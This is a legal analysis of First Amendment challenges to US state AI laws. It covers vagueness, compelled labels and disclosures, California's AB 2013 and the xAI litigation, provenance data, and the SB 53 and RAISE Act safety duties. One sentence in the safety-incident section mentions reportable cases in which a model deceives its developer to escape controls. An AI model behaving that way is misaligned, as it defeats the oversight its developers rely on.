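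"Harm" is the most likely of the five terms to make a law void for vagueness, especially a criminal law about speech, because it can include anything from a broken leg to hurt feelings. "Artificial intelligence" usually makes a law too broad rather than too vague. "Realistic" and "materially deceptive" are much less likely to void a law if the bill ties them to what a reasonable viewer would believe. That test leaves some close cases, but juries regularly apply similar tests.

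"Reasonable care" is the standard in ordinary negligence cases, so a court is unlikely to void a civil law merely for using it. The table's wording gives a developer more certainty, but it might let a company complete the listed tests and ignore an obvious unlisted danger. A legislature could keep the general standard and treat the listed steps as a safe harbor, presuming that a company that follows them has taken reasonable care.

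### Applying a vague word to millions of requests

A newspaper editor who is unsure about a cartoon can look at it and ask a lawyer before deciding. The developer of a general-purpose model has to turn the same legal term into an automatic rule before seeing any requests. If an image generator receives ten million requests a day and one in a thousand is borderline, the rule must cover 10,000 borderline cases a day. The software also lacks information about whether a user will publish the picture, add a caption or keep it as a private joke.

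Refusing all 10,000 does the developer little harm, while allowing them could bring thousands of penalties. The developer therefore has a strong reason to refuse, and users lose lawful pictures that no official has objected to. Marshall described the same effect in *Grayned*, on a smaller scale.

States can fairly answer a vagueness challenge by pointing out that courts expect businesses to study the laws that govern them, and that a company can ask a regulator what an unclear term means. "Reasonable" standards are also common in law. *Grayned* cites an earlier decision upholding a ban on picketing that would "unreasonably interfere" with access to a courthouse. A large developer also has lawyers, test results and records of past requests, so it may handle an uncertain standard better than an individual posting memes.

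The reply works well for duties such as testing a product. It is weaker for political content, because a speaker who must ask an official whether a joke about the governor is lawful almost needs permission to tell it. Informal guidance also may not protect a company from private lawsuits or from the next attorney general. Courts may have to weigh these arguments in xAI's challenges to Colorado's AI act and California's AB 2013, which covers training-data summaries. Both challenges include vagueness claims.

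### When scienter helps

A scienter requirement can make an unclear law fairer. Someone who knows that a recording is fake and sends it to trick voters is unlikely to be surprised that doing so was unlawful. The word "willfully" helped save Rockford's ordinance, and the knowledge requirement helped save the ban on aiding terrorist groups. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the lack of such a requirement counted against a criminal loitering ordinance.

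But *Vagueness as Impossibility* points out that scienter usually concerns the facts and does not require people to know that the law covers their conduct. It therefore cannot give meaning to an undefined word. If a bill forbids "knowingly generating a harmful image," a developer may know exactly what the image shows and still not know whether it is "harmful." Hawaii argued that the recklessness requirement in Act 191 limited the law, but Park found that it made the ban less clear, because the speaker had to be reckless about a risk that the Act did not define. A requirement that the speaker know the recording is fake and intend viewers to believe it would have been much clearer.

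A law can clearly define what it prohibits without requiring scienter, a guilty state of mind. Minnesota's nudification law lists the body parts it covers, but Kosseff describes it as imposing strict liability, which has no scienter requirement. Strictly requiring that an AI developer know about a particular output creates the opposite problem, because developers rarely have that knowledge and would almost never be liable. A state could instead penalize a developer that receives a report of a clearly defined kind of image and then fails to take specified steps to stop its model from producing more.

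## Labels and warnings on AI content (compelled speech)

Many AI laws require a statement instead of forbidding one. For example, a state might require a company to tell users that its chatbot is a machine, or require an advertiser to disclose that the family in a commercial is AI-generated. The Supreme Court treats a duty to speak as a restriction on speech, even though people can still say what they wanted to say.

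The first compelled speech cases involved beliefs. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Court held that public schools could not make the children of Jehovah's Witnesses salute the flag. *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) concerned George Maynard, who covered the state motto, "Live Free or Die," on his New Hampshire license plate because he disagreed with it. The state jailed him for fifteen days in the dispute that followed. The Court held that he had a right not to display the motto, even though he could have added a bumper sticker rejecting it.

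*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988) applied the same rule to compelled statements of fact. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what percentage of the money they collected over the past year had gone to charities. The figure was accurate, but someone who heard a low number might hang up before hearing the reason for it. The Court struck down the requirement and pointed out that the state could publish the figures itself. Because a law that compels speech changes what the speaker says, it is usually content-based and has to pass strict scrutiny.

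### The exception for commerce

States have more freedom to regulate commercial speech, which at its core does "no more than propose a commercial transaction." In close cases, judges consider three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983): whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

*Central Hudson* (1980) supplies the general test for laws that regulate commercial speech. A judge asks four questions in order:

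1. Does the speech concern something lawful, and is it free of deception? If not, the state may ban it.
2. Does the state have a substantial interest?
3. Does the law directly advance that interest?
4. Is the law no more extensive than necessary? Later decisions require only a reasonable fit.

New York lost *Central Hudson* on the last question, whether the restriction was broader than necessary. To save energy, the state had banned promotional advertising by electric utilities, but the ban also covered advertisements for efficient equipment such as heat pumps.

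*Zauderer* (1985) made the test easier for some required disclosures. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that people value advertising mainly for the information in it, so an advertiser has little interest in withholding a fact. Here a judge asks three questions:

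1. Is the required statement purely factual and uncontroversial, and is it about the speaker's own goods or services?
2. Is the requirement reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception?
3. Is it justified, and not unduly burdensome?

If a commercial disclosure requirement fails the first question, courts apply the *Central Hudson* test. They normally apply strict scrutiny if the speech is not commercial.

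The Court narrowed *Zauderer* in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to state on site and in their advertising that they had no license. Five justices ruled against both notices. *Zauderer* did not cover the first notice, because it described the state's services instead of the center's own and because abortion is a controversial topic. The second notice failed even if *Zauderer* applied, because California had shown only a hypothetical risk that women were confused, and because even a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry the 29-word notice, in as many as thirteen languages in some counties.

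The majority added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible" or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. AI labels are too new to fall in the first category, so a state defending one has to show that it is a factual, uncontroversial disclosure about a commercial product.

### What the three conditions mean

Most disputes about labels turn on the words "factual," "uncontroversial" and "unduly burdensome." The labels below are invented.

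| Condition | What courts ask | Would probably pass | Would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the statement accurate, and will ordinary readers understand it correctly? | "An AI model generated the voice in this advertisement" | "AI chatbots are known to damage memory" |
| Uncontroversial | Is it free of good-faith scientific dispute, and not part of a live political or moral debate? | "You are talking to an AI program, not a person" | "AI images steal the work of human artists" |
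| Not unduly burdensome | Can the speaker still get its own message across? | "Made with AI" in a corner of a printed advertisement | Forty words read aloud in a fifteen-second radio spot |

The memory label fails because of the word "known", for a reason the Ninth Circuit gave in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). California wanted a warning that glyphosate, a weedkiller, was "known" to cause cancer. The word had a technical meaning in the state's statute, but ordinary consumers would have wrongly taken it to mean that scientists agreed.

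*NIFLA* left some doubt about whether the topic of a required disclosure has to be uncontroversial or only the statement itself. If the topic has to be, almost any AI label is at risk, since people argue about AI. The better reading is that only the statement has to be. A company can dispute whether AI-generated voices are good for society without disputing that it used one.

### A price notice and a content report

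A lawsuit over New York's law on personalized prices tested that reading. Under the law, a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display this sentence beside the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that the words suggest something dangerous or invasive even when the data is harmless and the customer gets a discount.

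Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed *National Retail Federation v. James* in October 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) reprints much of his opinion. He held that the notice is necessarily accurate because the law applies only to prices set in the way the notice describes. He found the retailers' fears about customers' reactions speculative and said they had not identified any misleading word like "known." He wrote that even if regulating algorithms is controversial, the fact of how a store sets its prices is not necessarily controversial. Retailers also remain free to tell customers that such pricing benefits them.

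The retailers are right that the same alarming sentence covers both a loyalty discount and a markup based on someone's browsing history. But they can add a line of their own to correct that impression, which the pregnancy centers had little room to do on their billboards. The retailers appealed, according to MLex's *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling* (2025). The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, supports them and argues in *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) that Rakoff used the wrong test and that New York never showed any public harm. The second argument is more dangerous for the state because *NIFLA* requires more than a hypothetical problem. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, sided with New York. The state has enforced the law since November 2025, and the Second Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

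In August 2026, that court enforced one of *Zauderer*'s limits when it struck down a New York City law that made DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats give restaurants their customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The law required information about customers, not just about the apps' own services, according to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026). The price notice should pass on this point because how a store sets a price is a fact about the store's own offer.

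A state takes a greater risk by restricting an algorithm's recommendation than by requiring a notice about it. In September 2026 another New York federal judge, Valerie Caproni, blocked a provision that barred landlords from setting rents on the advice of certain software, though she called the case a "close call." *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that Caproni considered the recommendations commercial speech even though software generates them, and applied intermediate scrutiny.

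Requirements to report on content moderation are harder to defend than requirements to post price notices because they can force companies to state opinions. California's AB 587 made large social media companies report twice a year to the attorney general. The companies had to say, among other things, whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and what they did about each. X Corp. sued, and a trial judge applied *Zauderer* and sided with the state. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024).

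The appeals court reasoned that the reports did not advertise anything and forced each company to reveal its opinions on contested subjects. A company that classifies a post as "extremism" takes a position on what extremism is. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny. It suggested that California could have required companies to disclose whether they moderated certain categories of content, instead of making them define those categories in a public report. The state later settled and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

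New York has done better so far with a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act. Judge John Cronan dismissed X's challenge to it in August (Stempel, 2026). Neither court has to follow the other, so companies may have to give New York a kind of report that California cannot require. The details of a statute can matter as well. When the Second Circuit reviewed New York's older law on hateful conduct online, it asked the state's highest court what the law meant. Mann and Polster (2026), in *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*, explain that the law would survive as a factual disclosure under one set of answers and fail heightened scrutiny under any other.

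### Health warnings for social media users

Colorado wanted large platforms to show users under eighteen information about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. The information had to be backed by peer-reviewed articles or by a collection of sources the state would assemble. A platform could design its own notice or use a pop-up that would appear after an hour's use in a day, or at any time between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeat at least every thirty minutes. Each violation could cost up to $20,000.

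Judge William Martínez of the federal trial court in Colorado blocked the requirement in *NetChoice v. Weiser* in November 2025, before it took effect. He applied the three *Bolger* factors to the notices themselves. The notices did not advertise anything or refer to a particular product, and the platforms had an economic reason not to show them. He concluded that the notices were not commercial speech, so *Zauderer* did not apply. The platforms' ability to choose the wording made no difference, because Colorado still made them deliver its message.

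That use of the factors is questionable, because a warning on a cigarette packet does not advertise anything either, and no tobacco company profits from printing it. If judges look only at the required words, almost no warning counts as commercial and *Zauderer* covers very little. Martínez's alternative reason is stronger. Colorado argued that the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial, since users give their attention and data in exchange for the service. Martínez answered that the platforms also select and arrange other people's posts, which is expression under *Moody*.

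Applying strict scrutiny, Martínez accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing minors, but found that the state could inform them itself or offer companies incentives to do so. Colorado replied that a lesson at school can't replace a notice at the moment of use. That seems like common sense, but the state had offered no evidence for it, and Martínez doubted that a small gain in effectiveness would be enough.

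The notices might have been unconstitutional even if treated as commercial speech. A federal appeals court had already treated Texas's required health warnings on pornographic websites as commercial speech but still blocked them because the health claims were in dispute.

Forty-three states and the District of Columbia backed Colorado's appeal (Curley, *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*, 2026). But Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, according to WLF's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), so no higher court will review Martínez's reasoning at this stage.

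#### The Minnesota suit

Minnesota's law goes further than Colorado's. It requires a warning every time anyone, of any age, opens a covered platform. The warning stays until the user leaves or acknowledges "the potential for harm," and users cannot switch it off. The trade group's lawsuit, NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 29, relies on the Colorado ruling and quotes some of the warnings that Minnesota's health department has approved, including "Social media use may negatively impact your mental health" and "The app shows what gets clicks, not what is true."

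The first statement is cautiously worded, although NetChoice cites a 2023 advisory in which the US Surgeon General acknowledged gaps in the evidence on young people and described benefits as well as risks. The second statement accuses a company of making editorial choices in a particular way, and it would very likely fail any test stricter than *Zauderer*. The law also requires a crisis hotline's number, which is simply a fact. A platform may not add anything to the label that obscures the warning, and none of the approved warnings is attributed to the state.

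SAVE, a suicide-prevention group, supports the law and condemned the lawsuit, MPR News (2026) reported. MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general telling the court that there is "little risk that the Act will chill speech." He may be right, since nobody has to delete a post, but Maynard won his case even though his license plate did not stop him from saying anything. Hoggard (2026) reported in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* on July 1, the day the law was due to take effect, that it was on hold during the litigation. In August the state was still asking the judge to dismiss the case.

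### Four duties to label AI

#### Telling users that a chatbot is a machine

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, partner or other relationship. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, the operator must clearly say that the chatbot is artificial. The operator is the speaker, and most of what its chatbot says is not commercial speech. But the notice describes a product that the operator offers to consumers, and is required only when they would otherwise be deceived. *Zauderer* therefore probably governs, and the requirement should be upheld.

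A judge who followed Martínez might apply strict scrutiny instead. The state would still have a good argument, because the Court in *Riley* said in a footnote that North Carolina could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A notice that a chatbot is a machine likewise tells people who or what is addressing them.

Some parts of SB 243 are harder to defend. At least every three hours, an operator must remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Advice to take a break is not a fact about the product, and suitability is a matter of judgment. Both statements look more like Colorado's notices, so a court could strike them down and still uphold the notice that the chatbot is artificial.

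#### Visible labels on synthetic media

If a state required a visible label on every AI-generated image that anyone posts, the speaker would be the user, and most posts would not be advertising. Strict scrutiny would probably apply, as it did to California's labeling requirement for election parodies. The rule would very likely fail because it would cover a protest poster, a birthday card and a picture of a dragon that no one could mistake for a photograph. A rule limited to realistic pictures of real people would be better tailored to preventing deception, but outside advertising it would still have to survive strict scrutiny.

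FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues that broad labeling rules could even help deceivers, who will use tools from elsewhere or leave the label off. If viewers get used to seeing labels on AI images, they may trust an unlabeled fake more than before. The labels would also cast suspicion on honest work. This is a prediction, and the size of the effect is an empirical question, but under strict scrutiny the state would need evidence to answer it.

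#### Hidden provenance data

California's SB 942 regulates developers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must embed hidden data in each file, listing the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also provide a free tool that detects this data and offer users an optional visible label. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to August 2, 2026. It also added duties that start later for large platforms, which must show users the provenance data they find, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices.

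FIRE objected to a similar Washington bill, HB 1170, arguing that compelled speech is suspect whether it is "an opinion, or fact, or even just metadata." It also said the bill covered nearly all AI media without being aimed at any specific problem. FIRE accepts that the government can require some factual disclosures about commercial products, such as the country of origin of meat, but does not think this exception extends to blanket disclosure of AI use.

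The usual reply is that people who see the content gain accurate information. New York's attorney general defends the price notice by arguing that it lets shoppers make more informed decisions, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*. That reply is not enough on its own, because the people North Carolina's fundraisers called would also have gained accurate information. California must also show that the data is a commercial disclosure.

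A state has a reasonable case for requiring developers to embed data in a file that identifies the AI product that made it. The developer is the speaker, and the data is factual, much like a meat label that records where the animal came from. It does not alter the visible picture, so it interferes with the user's message far less than a visible label does. *Zauderer* probably governs, and the requirement probably passes. But the data stays in the file after the sale, when the picture has become the user's own speech. If the file's unique identifier could be traced to an account, someone who posted an anonymous cartoon of a governor could argue that the law helps officials find them. That objection would be much stronger than the developer's objection to being made to speak, but a state could avoid most of it by forbidding developers to link the identifier to a person.

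#### Synthetic performers in advertisements

A 2025 New York law requires anyone who produces or creates an advertisement that they know contains a synthetic performer to disclose that fact conspicuously. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that looks like a human performer but not like any identifiable one. The law exempts audio advertisements and many advertisements for films, television programs and video games.

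*Zauderer* almost certainly applies, because the advertiser is the speaker and an advertisement is the clearest kind of commercial speech. "This advertisement contains a synthetic performer" is factual, short and easy to verify. The dispute would be about the state's reason for requiring the label, since Rakoff distinguished the price notice from disclosures that serve only "consumer curiosity." If a face cream advertisement shows a generated woman with clear skin, viewers may believe that the cream worked on somebody, and the label corrects that. A generated crowd in the background of a car commercial misleads few buyers about the car. New York can defend the law more easily in the face cream case, but a challenger attacking the whole law would have to show that advertisements like the car commercial make up a large share of those it covers.

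## Required disclosures about models and their training data

California's AB 2013 works much like the hypothetical data bill. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to build it. Because the developer is clearly the speaker, a court can decide how much a company may withhold about a product the public uses without deciding whether a model's output is speech.

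### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2024, and developers have had to comply since January 1, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that it covers systems released or substantially changed since January 1, 2022, including free ones. It has no exception for small developers or for models that anyone can download. Someone who substantially modifies another company's model also counts as a developer. The summary goes on the developer's own website and must cover twelve topics:

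- Origin: the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- Content: the number of data points (ranges are enough), the types of data points, and whether the datasets include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information.
- Dates: when the data was collected, and when the developer first used it.
- Purpose and handling: how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data.

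The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal entities. It sets no penalty of its own. The attorney general would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices.

It is unclear how detailed a summary under AB 2013 must be. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) noted in January that the attorney general had issued no guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted disclosures instead of suing. OpenAI's was especially general, grouping the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. xAI has posted a similarly broad disclosure. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on her drawings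 might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

### The three claims in *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, is too vague to follow, and compels speech. Judge Jesus Bernal, of a federal trial court in California, refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win on any of the three.

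The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Whether a disclosure law takes that property depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably expect to keep the secret. Sokhansanj thinks AB 2013's reach back to 2022 could help xAI, since some developers built their models before the law existed. But xAI had not said which secrets it would lose. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, but faulted the company's "generalized, abstract pleading." AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that he also noted that a company can sue for compensation if a taking occurs. A company may hesitate to describe a secret in a public complaint, but courts can let it file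 the details under seal.

The vagueness claim failed mainly because the statute follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of what to include. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints this part of the ruling. xAI objected that the law does not define "dataset," but Bernal observed that the company had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. xAI also objected that the list is not exhaustive, so a developer cannot know what else to include. Bernal answered that a statute can be clear enough with no list at all. He put off deciding one of the company's better points, that the law refers to "training" data in some places and data used in "development" in others, because he wanted evidence about what legislators meant and how the industry uses those terms.

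#### Why the summaries counted as commercial speech

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit presumptively applies strict scrutiny to laws that require disclosures to the public, unless the speech is commercial. A summary of training data does not propose a sale, but Bernal relied on appeals court decisions that had treated disclosures as commercial when they inform people about "actual or potential" transactions. He reasoned that the summaries help people choose among competing models. For example, someone who plans to ask a model medical questions may want to know whether it was trained on medical data.

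xAI argued that California's real aim was political. In its view, the state wanted to expose data it considers biased and so put pressure on developers to change what their models say. Bernal found that the passage about bias that xAI quoted came from a labor group supporting the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Some people may well choose a model by its politics, he wrote, but they are entitled to.

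He then applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. *Central Hudson* required California to have a substantial interest, and Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of information about training data. The test also required the law to advance that interest directly. He accepted for the time being that it did, but said that evidence might later show that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions. He did not have enough information to decide the last step, whether the law demands more than necessary.

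Bernal concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but had not shown that it was likely to. This is the most vulnerable part of his ruling. Under *Central Hudson* the state must justify its law, and the Supreme Court has said that the burden of proof is the same at the injunction stage as at trial, so a gap in the evidence about fit arguably should have counted against California.

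California's defense that the law informs consumers also conflicts with its defense that developers lose no trade secrets. If the state accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, developers will find it hard to argue that they have lost any secrets, but consumers will learn less, so the law will do less to advance the state's interest. Requiring more detail would tell consumers more but strengthen the developers' trade secret claim.

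### The appeal

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. It wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. The most detailed public reply to its arguments comes from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) (LASST), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups.

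xAI argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction, and quotes the Supreme Court's definition. LASST points out that the sentence in question actually calls this how the Court has "usually" defined the term. xAI also argues that it has no economic reason to publish the summaries, but LASST replies that the same is true of many ordinary product disclosures.

xAI has a better argument in the comparison with *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked California's requirement that platforms report on content moderation. Two of AB 2013's twelve topics concern purpose, namely how the datasets serve the system and why the developer cleaned them. LASST answers that nobody disputes why developers clean data. That is usually right, but a developer that removed racist posts from its data would have to explain why, and its explanation could reveal a view about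 what counts as racist. Unlike the law in *X Corp.*, however, AB 2013 names no such category and lets the developer choose its own words.

LASST compares the summaries to ingredient labels, and notes that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. A label lists what is in a food without revealing the whole recipe, but xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Whether a summary is closer to a label or a recipe depends on how much detail California requires, which is another reason the lack of guidance matters.

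The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supports California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its argument that courts should be less strict when they review laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, because AI companies otherwise control what the public can learn about their systems. California says the summaries help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. This is a reasonable consumer interest, but it gives some support to xAI's claim that the law is about bias.

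The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled as of November 28. The duty to publish remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

### Drug prices, emissions and conflict minerals

Forrest's question is difficult because consumers could find almost any fact about a company useful. Appeals courts have drawn the line in different places.

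#### Drug prices

Oregon makes drug manufacturers report to a state agency how and why they set certain prices. The agency publishes the reports unless they contain confidential trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), in an opinion by Judge Lucy Koh. The court treated the reports as commercial speech because they contain "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market and have no separate expressive meaning. It applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted that Oregon had a substantial interest in narrowing the gap between what sellers and buyers know.

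Bernal relied partly on *Stolfi*, so xAI has attacked that decision too. In its Supreme Court filing, *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), xAI warns that states could go on to demand that Rolex explain its prices or that Goldman Sachs reveal how many hours its junior bankers work. The Rolex example looks hard to distinguish from Oregon's law, but the Goldman Sachs example is about a company's staff rather than the price or content of anything it sells.

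*Stolfi* also rejected a trade secrets claim, reasoning that drug companies have less reason to expect secrecy because their industry is highly regulated. That reasoning would help California less, since few laws dealt specifically with AI when developers built their 2022 models. The drug manufacturers' trade group has asked the Supreme Court to review both the speech and the property rulings, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026). Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reported that in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case. If they reverse *Stolfi*, Bernal's ruling will lose much of its support, although LASST argues that older Ninth Circuit cases would be enough to sustain it.

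#### Greenhouse gas emissions

Nine days before the argument in xAI's case, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to estimates in The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The panel sorted the statements that the laws require into three groups.

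The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's comparison of these figures to "product warnings in capital markets," since high emissions may signal a risk to investors. The requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, and the court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. The court credited studies in which such mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. California will have a harder time defending AB 2013 if it cannot produce comparable evidence that the law's training data summaries help anyone.

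The panel blocked a requirement that companies report Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and others in their value chain. It held that statements about other people's conduct were too far removed from a company's own business to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the figures would not have been accurate enough to justify the requirement, because companies would have had to collect them from third parties or estimate them from industry averages.

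The court also blocked SB 261, which required reports on a company's financial risks from climate change. The reports would have involved predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and judgments about how climate change should affect the company's plans. The court considered them opinions on a politically contested subject.

These rulings are all preliminary, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court could still review them. For now, they give California a fairly good answer to Forrest. Under them, a state may require a company to disclose facts about its own operations that matter to a transaction, but must meet a much stricter test to require estimates about others or predictions about contested subjects.

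#### Conflict minerals

After Congress passed a law in 2010 to reduce the funding of armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to investigate the origin of certain minerals in their products. Some had to state, in a filing and on their websites, that a product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'" In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held 2–1 that requiring this statement violated the First Amendment. The court limited *Zauderer* to advertising and point-of-sale labels, and added that the requirement would fail *Zauderer* anyway, partly because calling a product "conflict free" or not assigns moral responsibility for a war.

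The court objected to the description but not the investigation, and it left the rest of the reporting duty in place. Its narrow reading of *Zauderer* would weaken California's case, because developers post their summaries on websites rather than in advertisements. But the Ninth Circuit already reads *Zauderer* more broadly, and AB 2013 does not require developers to describe their models in morally loaded words. Nguyen made a similar distinction in the climate case, noting that nobody had to "attribute culpability" or assign moral significance to their emissions.

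The table applies these decisions to disclosures that a state might require from AI developers.

| Precedent | What decided it | An AI disclosure that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug prices (upheld) | Economic facts about a product on the market | Whether the developer paid for its training data |
| A company's own emissions (probably valid) | Factual information about its own operations | How much electricity a training run used |
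| Other companies' emissions (probably invalid) | Uncertain figures about third parties | The carbon footprint of every supplier of chips and data |
| Climate-risk reports (probably invalid) | Predictions and value judgments | A forecast of how AI regulation will affect the developer's business |
| Conflict minerals (invalid) | A moral label that the government wrote | "This model has not been found to be fair to artists" |

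Most of AB 2013's twelve topics resemble the first two rows. A problem could arise when a developer buys data from a broker that will not say where it came from. If California made the developer trace every original source, the duty would start to resemble the duty to report other companies' emissions. But the statute refers to "sources or owners," so naming the broker may be enough. AB 2013 therefore has a good chance of surviving the present appeal, but it is less certain to survive a full trial.

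### Safety disclosures under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to disclose information about the models' dangers rather than their training data. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This broadly means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties.

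Sokhansanj warns that if courts accept xAI's arguments against AB 2013, both safety laws would also be in doubt. But some duties in these laws require much more opinion than others.

| Required disclosure | Main audience | Fact or opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a safety incident | State agency | Mostly plain fact |
| Safety framework | Public | A fact about company policy, with judgments in it |
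| Summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment | Public for released models; state agency for models in internal use | Test results are facts, but the conclusion is a contested prediction |

#### Incidents

California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and people are injured as a result, the theft and the injuries are facts about the past. SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to escape controls. These require more interpretation, because engineers may disagree about whether the model deceived anyone or made a mistake. A duty to describe what happened should still be relatively easy to defend, because the developer can report the model's actions without taking a position on AI policy.

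#### Safety frameworks

The Ninth Circuit said in *X Corp.* that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech. A published safety framework is partly similar, because whether a company has a certain policy is a matter of fact. Several developers had also published frameworks before SB 53 required them.

However, SB 53 also lists topics the framework must address, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous enough to create a catastrophic risk. A developer that considers such fears exaggerated still has to write about them. This resembles the demand that social media companies define extremism, but SB 53 concerns what the developer's own product can do rather than what other people may say. The developer also sets its own thresholds. On balance, the framework requirement should survive a constitutional challenge, though a court might reject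 particular topics.

#### Risk assessments

Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 questions about handling dangerous viruses, and the model answers 31 correctly. That score is a fact about a product, much like a crash-test result. If the developer must also say whether the model poses a low or high risk of catastrophe, it must make a prediction on which experts disagree. The closest precedent for requiring such a prediction is the ruling on climate-risk reports, which suggests that strict scrutiny would apply.

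Another Ninth Circuit decision, from 2024, blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on the risks their services pose to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to "opine on" children's exposure to harmful content. A challenger could argue that SB 53 likewise makes developers opine on catastrophic risks.

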